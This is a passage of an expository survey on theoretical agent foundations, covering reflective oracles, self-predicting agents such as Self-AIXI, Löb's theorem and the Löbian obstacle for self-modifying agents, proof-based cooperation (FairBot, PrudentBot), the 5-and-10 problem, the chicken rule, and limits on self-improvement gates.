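An example shows why the second result is compatible with the argument about the contrary sequence. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the next bit comes from a program that queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives 1 a probability greater than ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose $D$ has weight 0.1 and the other hypotheses together give 1 a probability of 0.6. The predictor's probability for 1 is then at least $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, so the oracle answers yes and $D$ predicts 0 with certainty.

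If $D$ is true, the bit is 0. The predictor gave this bit a probability of 0.46, so the weight of $D$ rises from 0.1 to $0.1/0.46$, or about 0.22. Suppose the other hypotheses still give 1 a probability of 0.6. If $D$ gave 0 for certain, the predictor's probability for 1 would be about 0.47, and $D$ would have to give 1. If $D$ gave 1 for certain, the predictor's probability for 1 would be about 0.69, and $D$ would have to give 0. So the oracle has to answer at random, making $D$ output 1 with probability 0.14, which brings the predictor's probability to exactly ½. As the weight of $D$ approaches 1, the probability that $D$ outputs 1 approaches ½, so the predictor and $D$ agree and the contrary sequence becomes a series of coin tosses.

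The third result uses the oracle to choose actions. Suppose pressing left has an expected value of 0.7 and pressing right 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.7 - 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than ½. It presses left if the answer is yes. It can't just calculate both values and compare them, because if they were equal, calculating them to any finite precision wouldn't show it. The oracle always answers, and either answer is fine when the values are equal.

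Suppose two agents of this kind play matching pennies, in which the first wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the second wins if they choose different sides. If the second agent were more likely to choose heads, the first would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, which is a contradiction. The only consistent oracle makes each agent choose heads with probability ½, although neither agent itself randomizes. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in every such game, the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively.

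### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

A grain of truth doesn't ensure good decisions if the agents also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The agent that wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always chooses heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the rounds, but the second could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first agent's pattern.

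Suppose an agent's prior gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. The agent never departs, so it never finds out that the hypothesis is false. Its forecasts of what actually happens can become accurate while its beliefs about what would happen if it departed remain wrong.

Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all agents do this, for any small margin, the probability that an agent's strategy is within that margin of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time.

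### Corrections and self-prediction

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and two of the 2016 authors, corrects the 2016 paper. It points out that the earlier paper suggested that reflective oracles meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't prove it or construct the list of strategies that the proof needs, and that it wrongly claimed that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. The 2024 paper supplies the construction and the proof for infinitely repeated games, and extends reflective oracles from bits to larger sets of symbols.

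The proof uses a program that predicts with a weighted average of all the strategies on the list. To calculate the probability of the next action, the program needs its own completed probabilities for the actions so far. It obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem and queries the oracle about that program instead of running itself, so there is no regress.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain why their result doesn't contradict earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved that no list of strategies can satisfy four particular conditions at once. One condition requires that for every strategy that randomizes, some deterministic strategy on the list always chooses an action that the randomizing strategy plays with more than some fixed probability. The list of oracle programs violates this condition because it includes a strategy based on Cantor's diagonal argument. In round $t$, this strategy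 asks the oracle what program number $t$ would do and does the opposite. If program $t$ is deterministic, the strategy gives program $t$'s choice zero probability in that round, so no deterministic program on the list can meet the condition.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that agents almost never randomize if their payoffs change by small random amounts, because exact ties then have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their own list is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-number changes to payoffs. The oracle can also share out missing probabilities so that two values are exactly equal.

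The same methods apply to an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions with a weighted average over a list of strategies, instead of planning its whole future. It then chooses the current action that looks best given those predictions. Catt and colleagues assumed that the list included Self-AIXI's actual strategy, but they didn't construct such a list. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the list of oracle programs satisfies this assumption.

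This gives Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about itself, but doesn't show that it eventually chooses as well as AIXI. The argument for that also needs a technical condition on how the agent values actions it doesn't usually take. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of strategies and environments, and Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for priors that favor simple programs in the standard way.

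### An agent inside its own hypotheses

Self-AIXI keeps one list of hypotheses about its own strategy and another about its environment, so what it learns about one doesn't affect its beliefs about the other. Meulemans and colleagues use a single list. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, gives probabilities for both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The weighted average of the universes gives a forecast of the agent's next action, called the self-model, and a forecast of what it will observe after each possible action.

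The agent updates the weights it gives to possible universes after its own actions as well as its observations. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two universes. In one, a careful engineer built the robot and the factory's doors, so the robot presses left with probability 0.9 and the door sticks with probability 0.1. In the other, a careless engineer built them, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. The robot's self-model therefore gives pressing left a probability of 0.6, and the robot expects the door to stick with probability 0.3. If the robot presses left, the weight of the first universe rises to $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$. The probability that the door sticks then falls to 0.2, because pressing the button is evidence about who built the door, even though it doesn't affect the door.

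For the same reason, when an agent of this kind plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues require each agent to give a positive probability to every possible history. If both universes gave the right button a probability of 0, the weights after pressing right would be 0 divided by 0, and the agent couldn't work out what would follow. This resembles Levi's view that an option is no longer open to someone who is certain not to take it. An agent can avoid the undefined fraction by including a universe in which everything happens at random among those it considers.

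If the prior also has a grain of truth, then with probability 1 the agent's forecasts of its whole future, including its own actions, approach the true probabilities. A standard bound on the total error is proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the true universe's weight in the prior. The bound for a universe with a weight of one in a million is twice the bound for one with a weight of one in a thousand.

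A grain of truth is harder to get for an agent inside the universe it models than for an outside observer, such as an astronomer. The agent's prior affects what the agent does, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior is supposed to include. If the prior includes only hypotheses that ordinary programs can approximate from below, it leaves out the agent's own behavior. Meulemans and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wyeth and Hutter that an agent with such a prior fails to learn certain adversarial sequences of actions and observations.

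Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. The first includes all programs that consult a reflective oracle in the list of universes. The second introduces the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions only about one particular weighted average of programs that can consult it. A reflective oracle redistributes the probability lost to programs that run forever, whereas the inductor leaves it out. The inductor requires all agents to have the same prior and to consult it only a bounded number of times per action. They can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while an agent with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

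Accurate forecasts don't ensure good decisions in this framework either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in general environments, for any set of deterministic strategies there are beliefs that make those strategies optimal and that the agents' experience never contradicts. The matching pennies players have beliefs of this kind.

### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any question. Let $M$ be a program that estimates this probability for the question of whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. $M$ uses no randomness and never consults the oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle's answer must be certain too. An estimate within ⅓ is accurate enough to tell a certain 1 from a certain 0,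 so $M$ always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts reflectivity.

The contradiction doesn't arise for programs that consult the oracle, because they receive a random answer and not the probability behind it. Not seeing the probability also limits what programs can compute with the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem using whichever reflective oracle it is given.

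Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, though no one can tell when they have settled. One such program lists all questions and works in stages. At stage $k$, it looks for a table that answers the first $k$ questions with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and rejects any table that already violates the rules for a reflective oracle. If it can't extend a table, it goes back and tries another. It can go back to any given level only finitely often, so the answer to each question eventually stops jumping and converges.

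A real agent could use the guesses from some stage as an approximation. But an agent that always stops at a computable stage is a computable predictor, so the argument about the contrary sequence applies to it too. The approximation can be accurate about programs the agent has had time to examine, but not about a program that runs the same approximation and does the opposite.

A second drawback, already part of Sifnaios's three-way trade-off, is that answers in borderline cases aren't definite. These cases arise whenever a contrary program makes a query about itself, and agents in games such as matching pennies are always in one.

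The definition also doesn't determine a unique oracle. Suppose a program asks its oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the answer. The oracle could always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin. Or suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Both keep left under some reflective oracles, both keep right under others, and each chooses at random under still others. The robots' programs and the layout of the aisle don't determine which oracle they have. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it.

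The freedom is even greater for programs that run forever, because the oracle can fill in their probabilities in any consistent way. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Only countably many of these distributions are limit-computable, so some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. However, every reflective oracle can be used to compute all the distributions over sequences that an ordinary program can calculate to any desired precision.

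The solution to the grain of truth problem assumes that all agents use the same oracle. The probabilities behind the oracle's answers must be the same for every agent, though the random answers themselves can differ. Suppose two robots are trying to pass each other. The first robot's oracle predicts that both will keep left, and the second's predicts that both will keep right. Each robot is certain what the other will do, but both are wrong, and they block each other. Each oracle is right about programs that consult it, but the other robot consults a different one.

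If the robots keep meeting, the first may learn that the second always keeps right, because "always keep right" is on its list of strategies. But a strategy that depends on the second robot's oracle in a more complicated way might not be on that list, in which case the convergence theorems don't apply.

Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and concede that it is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They find it more sensible for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own actions and its environment. They expect the convergence results to hold even if the environment doesn't consult an oracle, as long as the environment is on the agent's list.

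## What can an agent prove about its own reasoning and choices?

Reflective oracles would give an agent accurate probabilities about its own behavior, but no program can compute such an oracle. An agent that is an ordinary program can still search for proofs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) expect a self-improving agent to use formal logic whenever it needs very high confidence about the source code of its next version, though they concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Such an agent would want self-trust, meaning a proof that everything its own reasoning proves is true.

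### Two theorems about provability

Let $T$ be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). A proof is a finite text that can be coded as a number, so $T$ can express "$S$ has a proof in $T$" as a claim about numbers, abbreviated $\Box S$. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including $0=1$, so $\neg\Box(0=1)$ expresses the consistency of $T$.

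**Gödel's second theorem.** $T$ does not prove $\neg\Box(0=1)$.

**Löb's theorem.** If $T$ proves $\Box S \to S$, then $T$ proves $S$.

The sentence $\Box S \to S$ means "if $S$ has a proof in $T$, then $S$ is true". By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, the theory $T$ proves this sentence only if it also proves $S$, although one might expect a sensible theory to prove it for every $S$.

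The proof uses three properties of $\Box$:

- Checking: if $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$, because verifying a proof is a finite calculation that $T$ can carry out.
- Chaining: $T$ proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$, because one can join a proof of $A \to B$ to a proof of $A$.
- Self-checking: $T$ proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$, which is the checking property proved inside $T$.

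The diagonal lemma provides a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $S$":

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to S).$$

Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box S \to S$.

1. From the equivalence, $T$ proves $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to S)$.
2. By checking, $T$ proves that this implication has a proof. Chaining, used twice, turns that into $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box S)$.
3. Self-checking supplies $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box S$.
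4. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box S \to S$, so it proves $\Box\psi \to S$.
5. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
6. By checking, $T$ proves $\Box\psi$. Together with line 4, this gives a proof of $S$.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when $S$ is $0=1$. An implication with a false conclusion is equivalent to the negation of its premise, so $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$ is equivalent to $\neg\Box(0=1)$, the statement that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove $0=1$.

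### Notes from last week

A theory with self-trust would prove $\Box S \to S$ for every $S$, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every $S$. A consistent reasoner of ordinary strength therefore can't have self-trust. It can still hold, describe and run its own code. In fact, Löb's proof depends on the theory's ability to describe its own proofs.

The theorem also doesn't stop an agent that has a proof of $S$ from checking every line and concluding $S$. The difficulty arises when the agent knows that a proof exists but doesn't have it.

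*Vingean Reflection*, a post listing open problems about self-trust, describes an agent that is running out of memory, proves a difficult theorem $S$, and writes only the result in a notebook. A week later it needs $S$ again and finds the note. It can prove that it once proved $S$, which gives $\Box S$, but it can't infer $S$ from that, so it has to find the proof again.

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent could act on $\Box S$, or $\Box\Box S$, exactly as it would act on $S$, without ever inferring $S$. This makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to copy the decision of an identical agent. The first agent can prove that its copy proved $S$ with some number of boxes in front, but not how many.

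### A robot that wants to replace itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified the most serious consequence for self-improving agents, which they named the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of similar agents, which in turn approve similar ones, like tiles repeating across a floor.

Suppose the factory robot takes an action only if it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe. An engineer offers it a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. The robot will switch only if it can prove that the new program's actions will be safe. It can't check those actions one by one, because the new program will meet situations that the robot can't foresee. It has to reason from the rule:

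1. The new program takes action $a$ only if it finds a proof that $a$ is safe. The robot can prove this by reading the code.
2. So if the new program takes action $a$, then $\Box(a \text{ is safe})$.
3. Therefore $a$ is safe.

Line 3 needs $\Box(a \text{ is safe}) \to a \text{ is safe}$ for every action $a$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions it already proves safe. The robot therefore can't approve the new program, even though it differs from the current one only in speed.

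The same reasoning applies if the robot considers keeping its present program. *Vingean Reflection* points out that most agents with a strict safety requirement of this kind would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe tomorrow.

Fallenstein and Soares work out what happens if a designer adds the missing axiom. In their model, an agent has a default action, and an untrusted component may suggest a different one if it supplies a proof that the replacement is at least as good. The axiom lets the agent approve its successor, but it makes the theory inconsistent, so the theory also proves that the successor's default policy is the worst possible.

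An agent that trusts its own future reasoning too much can also go wrong in ordinary reasoning. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice with the same source code. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

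An agent that uses standard set theory can't complete this argument because it can't trust its successor's proofs, so it presses the button. A remedy for the Löbian obstacle has to let the agent approve a faster copy of itself without letting it put off pressing the button forever.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy uses a series of theories. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, and that successor can approve one that uses $T_5$. Each successor uses a weaker theory than the one before, and after seven replacements the agent is using $T_0$ and can't approve another successor by this argument.

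Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite series in which each theory trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of replacements. This trust covers only sentences of the form "at every time $t$, a certain checkable fact holds", such as "up to time $t$, the agent hasn't destroyed the world." The claim that the button will someday be pressed doesn't have this form, so the agent can't rely on its successor's proof of it. Goals can fit the form if the agent adds up its rewards over time, giving later ones less and less weight.

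The agent still has to move to the next theory at every step. *Vingean Reflection* objects that an agent shouldn't need to rewrite itself each time it examines its own code. Another proposal, model polymorphism, lets an agent keep its program and trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals and only for future decisions. The agent can't rely on the copy's answer to the question it faces now.

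A dissenting post, *escaping the loebian obstacle*, argues that the problem disappears if an agent can hold beliefs outside its logic. An agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, though it can't prove this. That belief applies to any proof in the same logic, whoever wrote it, so the agent can trust a successor's proofs as it trusts its own.

This works for one replacement, but the agent's approval then rests on the outside belief, so it isn't a proof in $T$. If the successor may approve its own successors the same way, it no longer acts only on proofs in $T$, so believing that $T$ is sound isn't enough to trust it. The agent would need a further belief about arguments that use the first belief, which leads back to a series like $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$.

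Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, replace proof with expected utility because Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify it. They consider an agent that chooses a plan for all situations at once, and assume that payoffs depend only on outward behavior. For every plan that includes self-modification, some plan without it produces the same behavior and therefore the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

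Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust. An agent that chooses separately in each situation can fall into traps. Suppose it will press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first press. Two greens pay \$10, two reds pay \$5, and a mixture pays nothing. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red. Demski and colleagues can prove that this agent trusts itself if they assume it avoids such traps, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

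### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories with ordinary arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard constructed weaker theories that are consistent and contain an axiom amounting to "I am consistent". According to Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020), such a theory can even prove more sentences of roughly the form "every number has this checkable property" than PA can.

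These theories treat multiplication as a relation among three numbers instead of a function that always has a value. They can state and check that 6 times 7 is 42, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This matters partly because multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Ten doublings of 2 give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with more than 300 decimal digits. Gödel's argument, carried out inside a theory, needs large numbers to serve as the codes of long texts. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports Willard's proof that two of these systems break down if one adds the assumption that every product exists. Adding a generalized form of a computer's floating-point multiplication, which rounds its results, doesn't make them break down.

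Willard's consistency axiom also covers only particular methods of proof, such as the semantic tableau, which breaks down the negation of the sentence being proved until every branch contains a contradiction. Willard's theories prove $\neg\Box(0=1)$ without proving $0=1$, so at least one step of Löb's proof must fail for them.

An agent with a theory of this type could prove that its own proofs never contradict one another, but it would need other means to reason about calculations that multiply whole numbers without limit. Its consistency proof also wouldn't show that everything it proves is true, because a consistent theory can still prove something false.

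### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

Löb's theorem also makes some kinds of cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players that compare code defect if the other program differs even by a comma, and two players that simulate each other never finish. Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

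Take two FairBots, written by different programmers. Let $A$ be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second", and $B$ the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that both cooperate:

1. From the two source codes, PA proves $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$.
2. So PA proves that if $A$ and $B$ both have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains everything needed to prove each separately.
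4. So PA proves $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \land B$.

Each program therefore proves that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. Neither has to run the other, so they avoid simulating each other endlessly.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection looks just as consistent. If neither could find a proof, both would defect, and each would be right to. The theorem leads to cooperation because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation. Suppose a program instead searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two of these programs both defect.

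FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as PA proves nothing false. It does cooperate with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different theory. If the programs search only for proofs below a certain length, they always give an answer. Two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a theorem of this type for programs with limited resources.

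FairBot gets 2 points for cooperating with a program that always cooperates, but it would get 3 for defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

PrudentBot does its second search in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against this program only because PA contains no proof that the program cooperates. PA proves that the program defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. The claim that FairBot defects against this program is therefore equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove because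 of Gödel's second theorem.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that reasons by proof about its own choice can mislead itself. Suppose the left button pays \$5 and the right button pays \$10, and the agent knows both this and its own source code. It goes through a list of possible payoff tables in order, searching $T$ for a proof, up to some very large length, that each table is correct. As soon as it finds one, it presses the button with the higher payoff in that table.

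Let $S$ be the first table on the list, the sentence "if I press left I get 5, and if I press right I get 0".

1. From the agent's source code, $T$ proves that if $S$ has a proof, the agent presses left.
2. If the agent presses left, it gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't press right, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
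3. So $T$ proves $\Box S \to S$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $S$.

The agent finds the proof, presses left and gets \$5. (Because its search has a length limit, this too depends on the bounded version of Löb's theorem.) No step contains a mistake, and $S$ is true. People who study this puzzle, the 5-and-10 problem, call the proof spurious because the part of $S$ about the right button is true only because the agent never presses it, and the agent needed to know what would happen if it did.

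The agent would have pressed right if the correct table had been first on the list, so its income depends on the arbitrary order of its search. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes agents that use a safer order. They start from the highest possible payoff and take the first action that provably pays at least that much. With these buttons, such an agent first looks for one that provably pays at least \$10. If PA proved that the left button does, the agent would press it and get \$5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA can prove from the rules that the right button pays that much, so the agent presses right. This order doesn't give the agents self-trust. The post's first result describes a series of them, each deciding whether to continue, quit or explode, that fails to achieve it.

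### The chicken rule

Spurious proofs arise because an agent proves which button it will press before it has chosen. If it can prove that it won't press right, it can also prove that pressing right pays nothing, or that it pays a million dollars. Prediction methods that use probabilities have a similar problem, because the agent has to divide 0 by 0 to predict what happens after an action with probability 0.

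The chicken rule prevents the agent from finding such a proof. Before considering payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it won't press the left button and a proof that it won't press the right button. If it finds either, it immediately presses the button that the proof rules out.

An agent searches through proofs in $T$, up to some limit, and follows the rule that if it finds a proof that it won't press a certain button, it presses that button. Suppose it finds such a proof. Its run up to the button press is a finite calculation, so $T$ also proves that the agent presses the button, which makes $T$ inconsistent. If $T$ is consistent, the agent therefore never finds such a proof, and the rule never takes effect.

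The agent can now work out payoffs safely. A proof that pressing right yields 0, combined with the rule that it yields 10, would give a proof that the agent doesn't press right. A consistent $T$ has no such proof within the limit, as long as the limit for this first search is slightly longer than the one for payoffs. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem fails at its first line. To prove that a proof of $S$ would make the agent press left, $T$ would have to rule out that the chicken rule had already made it press something else. To do that, $T$ would have to prove its own consistency, at least for proofs up to the limit.

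The agent is deliberately built as a contrary program. Its predictor is a proof search, which finds no proof of what the agent will do rather than giving a wrong answer. Someone outside can still predict the agent by using the theory $T$ plus "$T$ is consistent", which proves that it presses right. If the agent has a length limit, $T$ itself also proves this, because the agent always finishes and a complete record of its run is a proof of what it did. But that proof is longer than any the agent examined.

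The rule has two drawbacks. If one of the buttons sets off an alarm, the agent can't prove within its limits that it will leave that button alone, so it can't meet a safety condition like the factory robot's. And if $T$ turned out to be inconsistent, the agent might press the alarm button because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

It also leaves some spurious conclusions in place. In a puzzle called the troll bridge, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying. If the agent crosses and $T$ is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose $T$ proved that crossing yields −10. An agent that crossed anyway would have had to find a contrary proof or use the chicken rule. Either would mean that $T$ is inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would yield −10. The agent can carry out this reasoning in $T$, so by Löb's theorem $T$ proves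 that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays. Because $T$ is consistent, the bridge would have held and crossing would have yielded 10.

### Judging improved versions

The factory robot accepts a new program only with a proof. It is one example of a gate, a procedure that decides whether to replace the current program with a proposed one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* investigates what automated gates in general can guarantee. The paper scores a program 1 if the program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than the current program, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

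No gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program scores 0, and the candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate then either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is. The paper acknowledges that for a fixed current program this result is close to Rice's theorem.

No gate can reliably do the easier task of finding one improvement in a series of proposals, even if it can read the code of the program that generates them. The generator can propose the contrary candidate first and then only copies of the current program. The contrary candidate outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise, so the gate either selects a program that isn't an improvement or misses the only one that is. A gate that tosses coins and errs with probability at most ⅓ is also impossible,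 because one could calculate its exact probability of accepting each candidate and use that to build a gate that never errs, which can't exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the contrary candidate harder to write, but it still exists.

A gate that accepts only changes proven to be improvements is sound if its theory is sound. It can't be complete, because replacing a program that runs forever may be an improvement even when the theory can't prove that the program runs forever. The paper shows that every such gate misses infinitely many improvements. This limit is in addition to the Löbian obstacle, which concerns successors that themselves act on proofs.

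Both guarantees are possible if the score counts only output produced within a time limit, such as the first 1,000 steps. The gate simulates each of a fixed number of candidates for 1,000 steps, so it needs more than 1,000 steps in total. A candidate that runs the gate to learn its verdict can't finish within the limit, so it scores 0 and the contradiction disappears.

But the limited score can rise while the true score falls, even without self-reference. For example, a program that solves all ten tasks just after the time limit has a limited score of 0 and a true score of 10. The next version solves one task immediately and gives up on another, so its limited score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5, and the gate has correctly accepted every update because each one raised the limited score. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

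These are worst-case results about gates that must handle every possible candidate. Programs may still be able to improve, and a gate for a narrower class of changes may still work. The theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a person, because they apply only to fully computable procedures.

### Does incompleteness rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply Gödel's theorems to physics. They suppose that a final theory is a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic and from which a computer could derive everything, including space and time. Some true sentences in the theory's language then have no proof. They take these to correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of certain black holes. They argue that a complete theory would therefore need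 "non-algorithmic understanding", which they represent by adding a list of truths that no program could produce. Because any simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses proving with computing. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and it can run any program. No general method can decide whether a given starting pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can always calculate the next generation without answering that question. Incompleteness limits what an observer can prove about the grid's whole future, but it doesn't stop the grid from changing.

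This reply is correct, and Wolpert's self-simulation lemma supports it. Wolpert's worlds contain a universal computer, so no program can answer every question about them. Yet a computer inside such a world can calculate the world's complete state at any chosen time.

The conclusion of Faizal and colleagues requires a physical process whose next step depends on an uncomputable answer, and Redden points out that nobody has shown that such a process exists. The physical examples that Faizal and colleagues give don't supply one. They cite a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum material, whether it has an energy gap above its lowest-energy state. That proof concerns idealized materials of unlimited size, and doesn't prevent a computer from simulating any finite piece for any finite time.

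Two of their logical steps are also doubtful. First, they take the claim that a theory can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity from Gregory Chaitin's work. But Chaitin's theorem concerns proofs that a particular string is complex, and the sentence "$n = n$" is provable for every number $n$, however complex. Second, they rely on John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that people can recognize truths no algorithm can reach, because they can see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true. But a person who sees this is assuming that the theory is consistent, and a program can make the same assumption, as PrudentBot does when it adds the consistency of PA to its axioms.

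In a post co-written with an AI agent, Kristiansen accepts that the universe can't be a simulation but argues that it could still be a computation that runs on nothing outside itself. Kristiansen needn't have accepted the first claim. The argument for it is that a simulator's computer could settle questions that the simulated world leaves undecided, so undecidability is evidence against a simulator. An outside computer might use stronger axioms and prove more, but because it would still be a computer, it couldn't solve the halting problem for the programs inside the simulation.
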